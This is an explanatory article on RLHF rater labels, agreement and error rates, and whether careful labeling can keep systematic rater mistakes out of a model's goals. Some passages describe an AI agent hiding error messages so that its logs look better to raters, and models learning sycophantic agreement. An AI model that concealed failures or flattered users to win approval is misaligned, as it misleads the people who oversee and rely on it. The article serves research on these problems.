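# Can careful human labeling keep rater mistakes from shaping an AI's goals?

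## How human labels train a model, and what careful labeling is meant to achieve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Chatbot companies use it to turn a language model, which at first only predicts text, into an assistant that answers questions and declines harmful requests. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. That judgment is a label, and the person who gives it is a rater (some sources say "annotator" or "labeler"). Developers use a large collection of labels to train a second model to predict which responses people will prefer, then use its predictions as the reward when they train the first model further.

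Raters make mistakes. They overlook false statements, and some favor whichever answer is longer. A model rewarded for such answers will produce more of them. Some AI safety researchers also worry that the model could acquire an unintended goal, a stable tendency to pursue something its designers never meant to reward, even in situations unlike its training. One proposed remedy is careful labeling, which means labeling so slowly and double-checking so much that too few mistakes remain to teach the model such a goal.

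### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Nathan Lambert adds in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course built on the same book, gives an example in which a rater compares two responses naming the capital of France. Response A is the single word "Paris." Response B adds that Paris has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The rater picks B. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers the chosen response, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly discard that rating and keep only which response won.

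The label now goes to the reward model, usually a language model that developers have altered so that it puts out a single number, the score r, for any response. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two Paris answers start with equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. The rater chose B, so training raises the predicted chance that B wins by widening the gap in B's favor. At a gap of 2 points, that chance is 88%. Other labels also affect the reward model, so a single label does not widen the gap indefinitely. If three in four raters prefer B, the gap that best fits their choices is the one at which sigmoid gives 0.75, which is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 points.

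Only differences between scores count in this arithmetic, so a high score means that raters would probably choose a response over the alternatives, not that the response is true. Lambert likewise notes that the "chosen" answer in the data is the better of those offered, and that all of them may be wrong. Training on a label adjusts a large set of shared parameters rather than storing a verdict about Paris, so the label also slightly changes the scores of other responses that resemble B, perhaps because they are longer or include a date. This generalization makes the reward model useful, because it has to score responses that no rater has seen.

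In the last step the model in training, called the policy, writes responses to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the policy maximizes

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a standard measure called the KL divergence and β sets how much drift costs. For this objective the ideal solution is known exactly: the odds of B against A equal the old odds multiplied by e^((r(B) − r(A))/β). With the gap of 1.1 points and β at 0.5, the policy becomes nine times as inclined toward B, relative to A, as it was before. The raters preferred B by only three to one.

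Raters don't need to look at any of these new responses. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), called the reward model a "vibe check" that measures what tends to look good to people, as a stand-in for solving the problem. Reward can also come from sources other than human labels. In mathematics and programming, a verifier (an automatic check such as an answer key or a unit test) can often replace the rater, and many teams use judgments from other AI models. Human preference matters most where no automatic check exists.

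### Mistakes, disagreements and patterns

A label error is a label that departs from what the designers intended to reward. In the Paris example, Hugh Capet took the French throne in 987, but French governments have since sat elsewhere, including for a century at Versailles. If the labeling instructions put accuracy first and the designers would count "the capital since 987" as false, then the rater who picked B without checking made a label error.

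Many disagreements between raters are not mistakes. Lambert asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different models, is better. Two raters can answer differently without either being wrong. The same is often true of judgments about offensive language. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* points out that the common practice of keeping only the most popular answer hides these splits. Two comments can both be labeled "toxic" even though raters leaned that way much more clearly on one than on the other. Agreement between raters also doesn't prove that their answer is right.

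Label errors can be random or systematic, and much of the argument about careful labeling depends on the difference. Among items with the same correct label, a random error is equally likely whatever the prompt or response contains. For example, a rater might mean to click A but hit B, with the same chance of slipping on every item. A systematic error recurs whenever some feature is present. A rater who has no time to check sources, and so picks whichever answer cites more of them, will make the same mistake every time the worse answer has more citations.

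Random and systematic labeling errors can have very different effects, even at the same error rate. If raters always know the right answer but misclick in 10% of comparisons, right answers win 90% of the time, and the best-fitting gap in reward is the logarithm of 9, about 2.2 points in favor of the right answer. The misclicks narrow the gap, but the reward model still ranks the answers correctly as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. If raters never misclick but always fall for invented citations, and one comparison in ten contains a wrong answer with such a citation, the error rate is again 10%. But a reward model that can detect citations then fits the labels best by scoring wrong answers with invented citations above right answers.

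Whatever causes raters' mistakes, a model can learn a pattern in them only if they correlate with a feature it can detect. The text of a response doesn't show which rater had a headache. But if the headache makes the rater skim long responses, the errors will correlate with length, which the model can easily detect. Lambert lists several human biases of this kind: toward longer answers, toward answers with a strong opening, and toward answers that flatter the user or agree with the user's stated beliefs. Such biases pass easily into the final model. The bias toward agreement is hard to remove through instructions because it often falls outside the criteria a developer would think to give raters.

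### The claim that good learning copies the mistakes

The best-known argument that these patterns are dangerous comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists many reasons to expect that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. In item 20, he argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback must learn an inaccurate picture of what people want.

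The fitting step above rewards a reward model for predicting the labels that people give. A reward model that represented only what the designers wanted would predict well where raters judged correctly and fail where they erred systematically. Each failure would add to its loss, so training would push it toward a model of the raters that includes their blind spots. More labels from the same raters would not help, and a more capable learner would only find the blind spots sooner. Yudkowsky calls this a fact about the environment and not about the optimizer. A policy that then searches for the highest scores will find some of them in cases that raters misjudge.

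Yudkowsky goes on to say that perfectly learning and perfectly maximizing what raters reward would be lethal. This is a much stronger claim than that a model will copy raters' errors, because it concerns perfect learning and unlimited optimization, which no present system has. It is also hard to see why a somewhat skewed reward should lead to catastrophe and not merely to somewhat worse behavior. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, is about that question. The claim about copying doesn't depend on the claim about lethality. It requires only that the errors be regular and that the model be good enough to find the regularity. However, Item 20 gives no error rates, so it leaves open whether raters working under much better conditions would still leave a pattern worth learning.

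### Ten thousand careful labels

Careful labeling appeared in its strongest form in the comments under *The Plan − 2023 Version*, a research agenda that the alignment researcher Wentworth posted on the forum LessWrong (johnswentworth, 2023). The agenda argued for a different line of work, but a commenter asked how item 20 bore on what looked like a tentative plan at OpenAI. In the commenter's reading, OpenAI hoped to get a concept such as "is this sentence true" or "is this reasoning deceptive" into a reward model, and then use that model to train an agent.

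The commenter granted that people who must judge ten million responses under time pressure will make systematic errors, but suggested that a reward model might need far fewer labels. If the set were, say, 10,000 and there were no time pressure, a great many people could double-check the labels until they were nearly certain that every one was correct. If the reward model then generalized properly, it could judge the remaining responses without the errors of hurried raters. The commenter offered this as a guess at OpenAI's thinking and asked to be corrected if it was wrong.

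Using a small number of comparisons makes careful labeling affordable. If five people each spent half an hour on each of 10,000 comparisons, they would need 25,000 hours, or about a dozen years of one person's full-time work, which a company could pay for. The same care for ten million comparisons would take some 12,000 working years. Commercial labeling is more hurried. Lambert describes a smaller contract, of about $500,000, under which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over some six weeks. The buyer is still refining the instructions during that time and expects to throw out a good part of the early batches.

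In the thread under *The Plan 2023 Version*, a participant called Leo answered that the techniques still to be invented were mainly about getting the model to generalize properly, not about being very careful with the labels. He divided the problem into two parts. The first is generalizing from labels that are certainly correct but cover only an easy subset of cases, which is where the 10,000 careful labels belong. The second is generalizing from ordinary human labels, which are wrong more often on hard cases, though nobody knows exactly where the errors are. Leo thought the first part was harder because researchers do not understand when generalization succeeds or which generalizations come naturally to a model. Another respondent agreed with the commenter that the rater problem still applied to building the reward model, but hoped it would be easier to solve there, partly because that model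 would not be aware of its own situation.

The word "easy" is a large limitation, because people can be nearly certain of 10,000 labels only if they choose cases clear enough to be certain about, while developers most want a trustworthy reward model for cases that people cannot judge. Researchers have studied both halves of Leo's split. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) measures how well models do on hard problems after training only on easy ones, for which correct labels are easy to get. To study flawed labels, Leike, Sutskever, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, in the paper discussed in the thread, trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones. The strong models consistently did better than their supervisors, which is some evidence that a capable model does not copy every mistake in its labels. But the supervisors were also models, and their mistakes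 may not follow the same patterns as human mistakes.

### Four conditions

Careful labeling can keep rater mistakes out of an AI's goals only if four conditions are met. Meeting one condition well can partly make up for meeting another poorly. For example, raters could err fairly often without much harm if all their errors were random.

1. Care makes errors rare. If 99.9% of the labels are correct, ten of the 10,000 are wrong. Anyone who wants to establish such a figure needs some way to know the correct labels, and a count of how many checkers agreed will not do, because five people can share one false belief.

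2. The errors that remain have no learnable pattern. Ten wrong labels on ten unrelated subjects teach a model almost nothing. Ten wrong labels on the only ten examples of a subtle statistical fallacy teach it that the fallacy is sound. Double-checking may even tilt the remainder toward patterns, because it catches one person's slip more readily than an error that everybody makes.

3. Errors stay rare once a policy is optimized against the labels. Here the average error rate is the wrong thing to look at. johnswentworth notes that an approximate objective is safe to optimize if it is approximately right everywhere. Let the score s lie within ε of the true value u for every possible response. If y has the highest score and y* is truly the best response, then u(y) ≥ s(y) − ε ≥ s(y*) − ε ≥ u(y*) − 2ε, so the policy loses at most 2ε. The guarantee vanishes if the score is badly wrong in even one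 region that the policy can reach. Labels that people checked before training began cover the responses that models were producing then, and a policy under training moves on to others. For that reason among others, developers prefer to keep collecting labels on the current model's output, which sits badly with a small set that took months to perfect.

4. Correct labels are enough to produce the intended goal. Suppose that all 10,000 labels are right. Then "prefer the true answer" fits every one of them, and so does "prefer the answer that careful checkers would believe". The two rules part only on cases where careful checkers would be wrong, and a set without errors contains no such case. Item 16 in *AGI Ruin* goes further and holds that training on even an exact objective does not make a system pursue that objective in new circumstances. Yudkowsky's example is evolution, which selected humans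 for passing on their genes and got creatures who use contraception. Leo is working on the problem and Yudkowsky expects such work to fail, but both place the main difficulty beyond the reach of better labels.

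## How often raters disagree, and how often they are wrong

Careful labeling is meant to reduce raters' error rate. Nobody knows exactly what that rate is to begin with, because most of the questions raters judge have no answer key. Researchers can more easily measure the agreement rate, which is how often two people give the same label to the same pair of responses. Someone who flipped a coin would agree with anybody about half the time.

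### Three early projects

The best-known figures date from 2020 to 2022, when developers first used RLHF on language models at scale. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. Their hired raters agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons. On a subset the researchers also labeled, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest.

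Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using data from about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. These raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group of unscreened raters, whose labels were not used for training, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

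Anthropic's figure was lower. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. They chose not to filter workers by agreement and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large and varied dataset would do as well as a smaller, more carefully checked one. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. Anthropic released the data, known as HH-RLHF, and many later audits examine it.

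### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every comparison has one right answer, and that each of two raters finds it with probability a, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. An agreement rate of 73% then implies that raters are right about 84% of the time, and 63% implies about 75%. In other words, raters would get roughly one label in six wrong in the first case and one in four in the second. (The equation has a second solution, in which raters are right only 16% of the time. Two people who are usually wrong agree just as often as two who are usually right.)

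The 63% figure measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, who may not have been equally accurate. The crowdworkers were right 63% of the time if the researchers were always right, and about 66% of the time if the researchers were right 90% of the time.

Comparisons also vary in difficulty, which makes the formula overestimate accuracy. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point to two comparisons in OpenAI's summarization data, one where 22 votes split 11 to 11 and another where all 22 went to the same summary. In an extreme case, raters would know the answer to 46% of comparisons and guess on the other 54%. They would agree on all of the first group and half of the second, or 73% overall, but they would be right only 73% of the time, not the 84% the formula gives. If errors are independent and raters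 never do worse than guessing, 73% agreement is compatible with any accuracy from 73% to 84%.

The summarization data allow a rough check on whether mistakes are independent. If researchers and raters are equally accurate and err independently, the majority verdict of three raters should match a researcher's choice about 78% of the time, up from 72% for a single rater. Stiennon and colleagues found 77%. However, this check cannot detect mistakes that raters and researchers share.

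Shared mistakes are the more serious problem, because they count as agreement. Two workers who both trust a dead link will choose the same bad response, which raises their agreement rate. Unless we assume that raters make mistakes independently, their disagreement rate gives us a minimum error rate but no maximum. When two raters disagree about a question with one right answer, at least one of them must be wrong, so 27% disagreement means that they err at least 13.5% of the time on average.

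Differences of taste distort the calculation in the other direction, since the formula counts one of two people who prefer different poems as mistaken.

### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is also hard to compare across tasks, because some answers are much more common than others. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

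κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept the same overall mix of answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When raters choose between two responses and pick each side half the time, the expected agreement is 50%, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46 and 63% gives 0.26.

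*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when a chatbot should apply a user's known preferences, shows how much correcting for chance agreement can matter. In one check of its materials, one person accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was zero because anyone who accepted everything would have agreed with the second person just as often. On a different question, where the two answers were about equally common, 99.25% agreement gave a kappa of 0.985. This matters for careful labeling, where the mistakes worth finding are rare. If 1% of labels are wrong, a checker who approves every label without reading it will agree with a perfect checker 99% of the time.

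Agreement has not risen much in some newer datasets. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labeled each of 5,651 comparisons between long research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.43 (using a version for more than two raters). Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. By the formula above, raters who agree this often could be right 83% of the time. A model that always knew the right answer would then match their labels 83% of the time, which is above the 71.4% that the paper treats as a practical upper limit on how well a model could predict the labels.

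Figures for other datasets are far higher. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, give a kappa of 0.890 for Nvidia's set of 40,476 comparisons, weighted to penalize large disagreements more than small ones. But they calculated it after collecting three to five labels for each comparison, keeping the three that agreed most, and dropping the comparison if even those three were far apart. For the earlier HelpSteer2 data, kappa was 0.878 after the same kind of filtering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, used all the HelpSteer2 labels, including the discarded ones, and got 0.389. The two HelpSteer2 figures come from somewhat different rating tasks, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

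Filtering out disagreements can raise measured agreement a lot. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students relabel 720 comparisons from Anthropic's data, two students to each. Dropping the 13% of comparisons on which the two students differed most raised the weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72 without changing any labels. A high kappa after filtering may mean the remaining labels are cleaner, but it doesn't show that raters rarely make mistakes.

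### Raters who disagree with themselves

Raters don't always give the same answer twice, so disagreement doesn't come only from settled differences of taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again three days later and picked the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample was small, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Still, these people were judging answers to their own questions, so no one else's taste affected the results.

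The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study labeled each pair of responses twice, once by choosing between them and once by scoring each separately. A student's two verdicts matched 60% of the time. Two students choosing between the same responses agreed 59% of the time. Many of the mismatches involved "no preference" on one side. Verdicts that favored opposite responses were much less common, at about 12%.

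Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone reverses their choice. The method comes from psychology experiments in which researchers secretly swapped photographs of faces that people had just chosen between. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. After half of the choices, a new page showed them the response they had picked, with a question about why it was better. For four of the 20 pairs, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected instead.

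Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a response explaining that Lucifer is called the "morning star" because the name refers to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other response, which said Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant defended it as specific and accurate.

The 91% doesn't measure how often raters choose wrongly, because each swap came after the participant had chosen, and the original choice may have been sound. The page also showed one response without the other, and a swap counted as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that this was not the response they had picked. Some people may have noticed a swap and not mentioned it. Counting answers to a questionnaire afterwards, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The experiment does cast doubt on whether making raters justify their labels in writing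 is a good safeguard, because people can write a fluent justification for the opposite of the label they chose.

Wu's participants also agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If the original raters and Wu's participants were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, each group was right at most 67% of the time.

### Labels without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels don't record a preference at all. They studied two datasets: PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people score how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. They used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs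 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure may overstate inconsistency, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request more harmful than the other in 392 of those pairs, which could justify a gap. In the other 281 pairs, the requests differed only in wording, and 29% of these pairs had scores more than 15 points apart.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person had given clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into four types:

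- Non-attitudes (57%), where the rater has no real opinion. One person scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- Constructed preferences (32%), which the rater puts together on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 once and 54 another time.
- Measurement artifacts (9%), where something goes wrong in the rating itself. A reply that merely repeated the user's prompt got 47 and 1, and the person who gave it 47 probably hadn't read it carefully.
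- Genuine preferences that have not fully settled (2%, a single case).

These percentages describe labels that had already turned out to be unstable, so they don't mean that only 2% of all labels are genuine. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between clearly better and worse responses rest on stable preferences. Scores on a 100-point scale may also drift more than choices between two responses do.

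In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Because less consistent raters tended to give lower scores, a developer could not simply average out the inconsistency by collecting more ratings from the same kind of people.

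It is less clear that the filtered verdicts are right. Strict raters may look consistent partly because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 can hardly produce a 15-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who misunderstands the instructions in the same way every time will also look consistent. They leave open whether filtering by consistency leads to better reward models.

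### Separating taste from mistakes

Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagree in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, another dataset, in which four people judged each pair of responses. Not counting cases where everyone saw at most a slight difference, raters disagreed about which response was better in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and noted the likely causes, often more than one for each.

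Differences in length were the most common cause of disagreement. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and people could reasonably prefer either. Other disputes were about formatting or how to read a vague request. When a user told the model to pretend to be a database server, one response described such a server and the other began to imitate it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that style, vague requests and similar matters influenced over 75% of disagreements. Errors in the responses, such as made-up facts, contributed to 14% of the MultiPref disputes and 24% of the HelpSteer2 disputes.

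Multiplying these shares by the rates of disagreement suggests that disputes involving a faulty response make up 5% or 6% of all pairs in each dataset. This figure is rough because the shares come from small samples and the people who classified the causes agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6). It also leaves out mistakes that all the raters shared. A choice based on taste can also be an error. For example, a rater who picks the longer answer for its length has made a label error if the designers told raters to ignore length.

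### Auditing the labels with AI models

AI models can also check existing labels. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used a committee of eight highly ranked reward models to check Anthropic's data. For 7.1% of labels, all eight models scored the response that the human had rejected higher. For another 18.7%, only one to three models agreed with the human label. Together, these make up the "over 25%" of the data with little or no agreement.

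Some of these labels are plainly wrong. Someone asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, and the rater preferred a reply suggesting that they ask the dog over one recommending a bed and toys. Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 40 comparisons from each level of agreement. When all eight models and most of the new raters disagreed with the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of cases to simple mislabeling. The rest involved taste, differing criteria, or two bad responses. By this count, simple mislabeling in the group where all eight models disagreed with the label makes up less than 5% of the whole dataset, though the other groups surely contain some too.

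The committee's votes can't be treated as correct answers. Its members disagreed on 56% of the labels. They also had to rank one response higher even when both were bad, and the new raters often found both bad in the half of the data about harmful requests. Like people, reward models can share mistakes. Many are trained on the same public datasets, including one labeled by the language model GPT-4, so a unanimous vote may partly reflect GPT-4's tendencies.

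Newer audits have the same difficulty. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 18.4% of randomly chosen labels in Anthropic's test data to be wrong. When two other AI models checked the same labels, all three agreed on only 48%, mainly because they used different confidence thresholds for calling a label wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates noise with an algorithm, which flagged 39% of the labels in Anthropic's data but under 4% of those in the original HelpSteer dataset.

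The table collects the results for Anthropic's data. Some checks covered only part of it.

| Who or what checked the labels | Labels in conflict with the check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers (Bai and colleagues) | about 37% |
| 50 new raters (Wu) | 44% |
| At least five of eight reward models (Yeh and colleagues) | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (*First-Order In-Context Shapley*) | 18% |
| A noise-estimating algorithm (*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*) | 39% |

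Each of these figures mixes raters' mistakes with differences of taste and mistakes by the checker, so none is a true error rate. But even an error rate of 5%, close to the narrowest counts of plain mistakes, would leave 500 wrong labels in 10,000. Careful labeling would have to find and fix 490 of them to reach 99.9% accuracy.

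## Why rater mistakes follow patterns

Reward models can tolerate a fair number of random errors but tend to reproduce systematic ones, so the mistakes that careful checking misses matter much more if they have a common cause. For example, raters may share a false belief or all read the same incomplete record of what a model did.

### Facts that raters don't know or don't check

A response that defends a popular misconception can persuade people who don't know the belief is false. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions and produced two replies to a user who states one. One reply corrects the user and explains why, and the other argues that the user is right. The researchers made the second reply persuasive by generating 4,096 versions and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers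 judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions (those that the language model Claude 2 rated more likely to be true). Flattery is an unlikely explanation, because the workers were judging replies to somebody else. They sometimes couldn't tell which of two well-argued replies was correct.

Raters also skip checks that they could make. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to look for seven kinds of error in chatbot responses and told them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. The workers marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary responses. When the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves, they found factual errors in 20.3%. The workers probably missed errors because they worked quickly. They were paid 60 pence per pair of responses and earned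 a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair.

### Confident answers

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to spot. They told the models to answer either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and showed the crowdworkers only the responses. The last column below assumes that every error the workers marked was real, so the true share of missed errors could be higher.

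| Instruction to the model | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by researchers | Share missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in exactly the wrong order. Adding more workers of the same kind would have made the ranking look more certain without correcting it.

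The researchers' own check covered just 300 responses for each kind of error, and they acknowledge that it wasn't strictly unbiased. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, which helps explain why they contained fewer errors but not why workers thought they contained more.

One visible fault can also affect how a rater judges the rest of a response. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed workers a response that the model had written for a different prompt. Workers marked these responses as less factual, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the request.

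### Length and formatting

People rely on surface signs such as length partly because the signs are often informative. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters compared answers whose relative quality had been set in advance. About 66% of their advantage over chance in picking the better answer was associated with length, but the better answers also tended to be longer, so much of this may have been sound judgment. The preference for longer answers can also be small. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

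*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many popular reward models. When only one of the two responses had list-style formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. They may have preferred the lists themselves, or the better answers may have happened to use them. To test this, the researchers had a language model rewrite responses to add length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, adding one of these features made people slightly less likely to choose the response (a correlation of −0.12), and they picked the flattering version only about half the time.

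Raters often see through padding and jargon when nothing of substance comes with them. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, they did much worse with falsehoods stated confidently. Raters can notice padding just by reading, but they have to look things up to find a false statement. I expect surface signs of quality to mislead raters most when the quality itself is hard to check.

Trying to remove a preference for length altogether can increase other errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which balancing the data by length more than doubled a reward model's failure rate on prompts where raters favored the longer response.

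### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues also looked for patterns in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and how well they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula much like the one for reward models:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much that feature counts. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of labels not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

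But agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how strongly each response endorsed them. In Anthropic's data, raters chose the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, with the remaining pairs tied. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on responses to their own prompts, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

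Much of the agreement was deserved. When the user had made a valid factual claim, raters favored the more agreeable response by over 14 points both in Anthropic's data and on Chatbot Arena. The most worrying result concerned moral claims that the grader judged invalid, where Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points and Anthropic's raters by 3.4. Community Alignment's raters favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

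Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this difference comes partly from how each project collected its labels. Chatbot Arena voters often judge replies to their own opinions, while Community Alignment asks people to compare responses in a study of diverse values. If so, developers can reduce a bias toward agreement by changing who labels and how. Even when raters are right to prefer a reply that agrees, a reward model could learn from their labels to reward agreement in general.

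### Failures that raters can't see

A rater may know the subject well, check everything on the screen and still choose wrongly because the screen leaves something out. In a 2017 experiment, people training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball watched it through one camera and couldn't tell a real grasp from a hand that was merely between the ball and the camera.

Lang, Foote and colleagues analyzed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their main example, an AI agent has to install some software, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the software, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

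Some invented numbers show how hiding can pay. Suppose that a successful installation is worth 10 points, doing nothing 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a hidden failure −6, since the user doesn't find out about it. The installation works half the time. On average, an agent that leaves errors visible is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5 points

and an agent that hides them is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 points.

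But the rater has to guess what a silent log means. If the rater sees a 20% chance that it conceals a failure, and otherwise assumes that the agent did nothing, a silent log looks worth 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2 points. The agent that hides errors then appears to be worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = 4.4 points.

The rater's labels therefore favor the worse agent. They would favor the better one only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

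Lang and colleagues prove a general result about such cases. How good a policy looks to the rater always equals

true value + overestimation − underestimation

If training produces the policy that looks best to the rater, and this isn't the policy that is best, then it looks better than the best policy but is worse. That can happen only if the rater overestimates it more or underestimates it less. The researchers call the first case "deceptive inflation", whether or not the AI intends to deceive anyone. They call it "overjustification" when a policy gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating it. For example, a doctoral student might spend a whole weekly meeting on proof of last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

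The theorem assumes unlimited labels and a perfectly optimized policy, and it doesn't estimate how often raters miss hidden failures. But it identifies a kind of mistake that raters can't fix by taking more time. A hundred careful raters who read the same log, with the same beliefs about silent logs, will all reward the same hidden failure. Even knowing exactly what the raters believe may not be enough to infer their preferences. In the software example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so no label based on the log can show which the rater would prefer.

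### Vague instructions

In many labeling tasks, raters only choose which response is better. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that people often use different criteria when they give a single overall verdict. Differing criteria mainly cause disagreement, but if most raters settle on the same criterion and the designers had another in mind, those raters will make the same mistake.

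In the study by Hosking and colleagues, one group of workers gave each response an overall score based on how happy they imagined they would be with it. Refusing to answer lowered these scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Another group went through a list of possible errors before giving overall scores, and this changed what the scores measured, since they followed those errors more closely.

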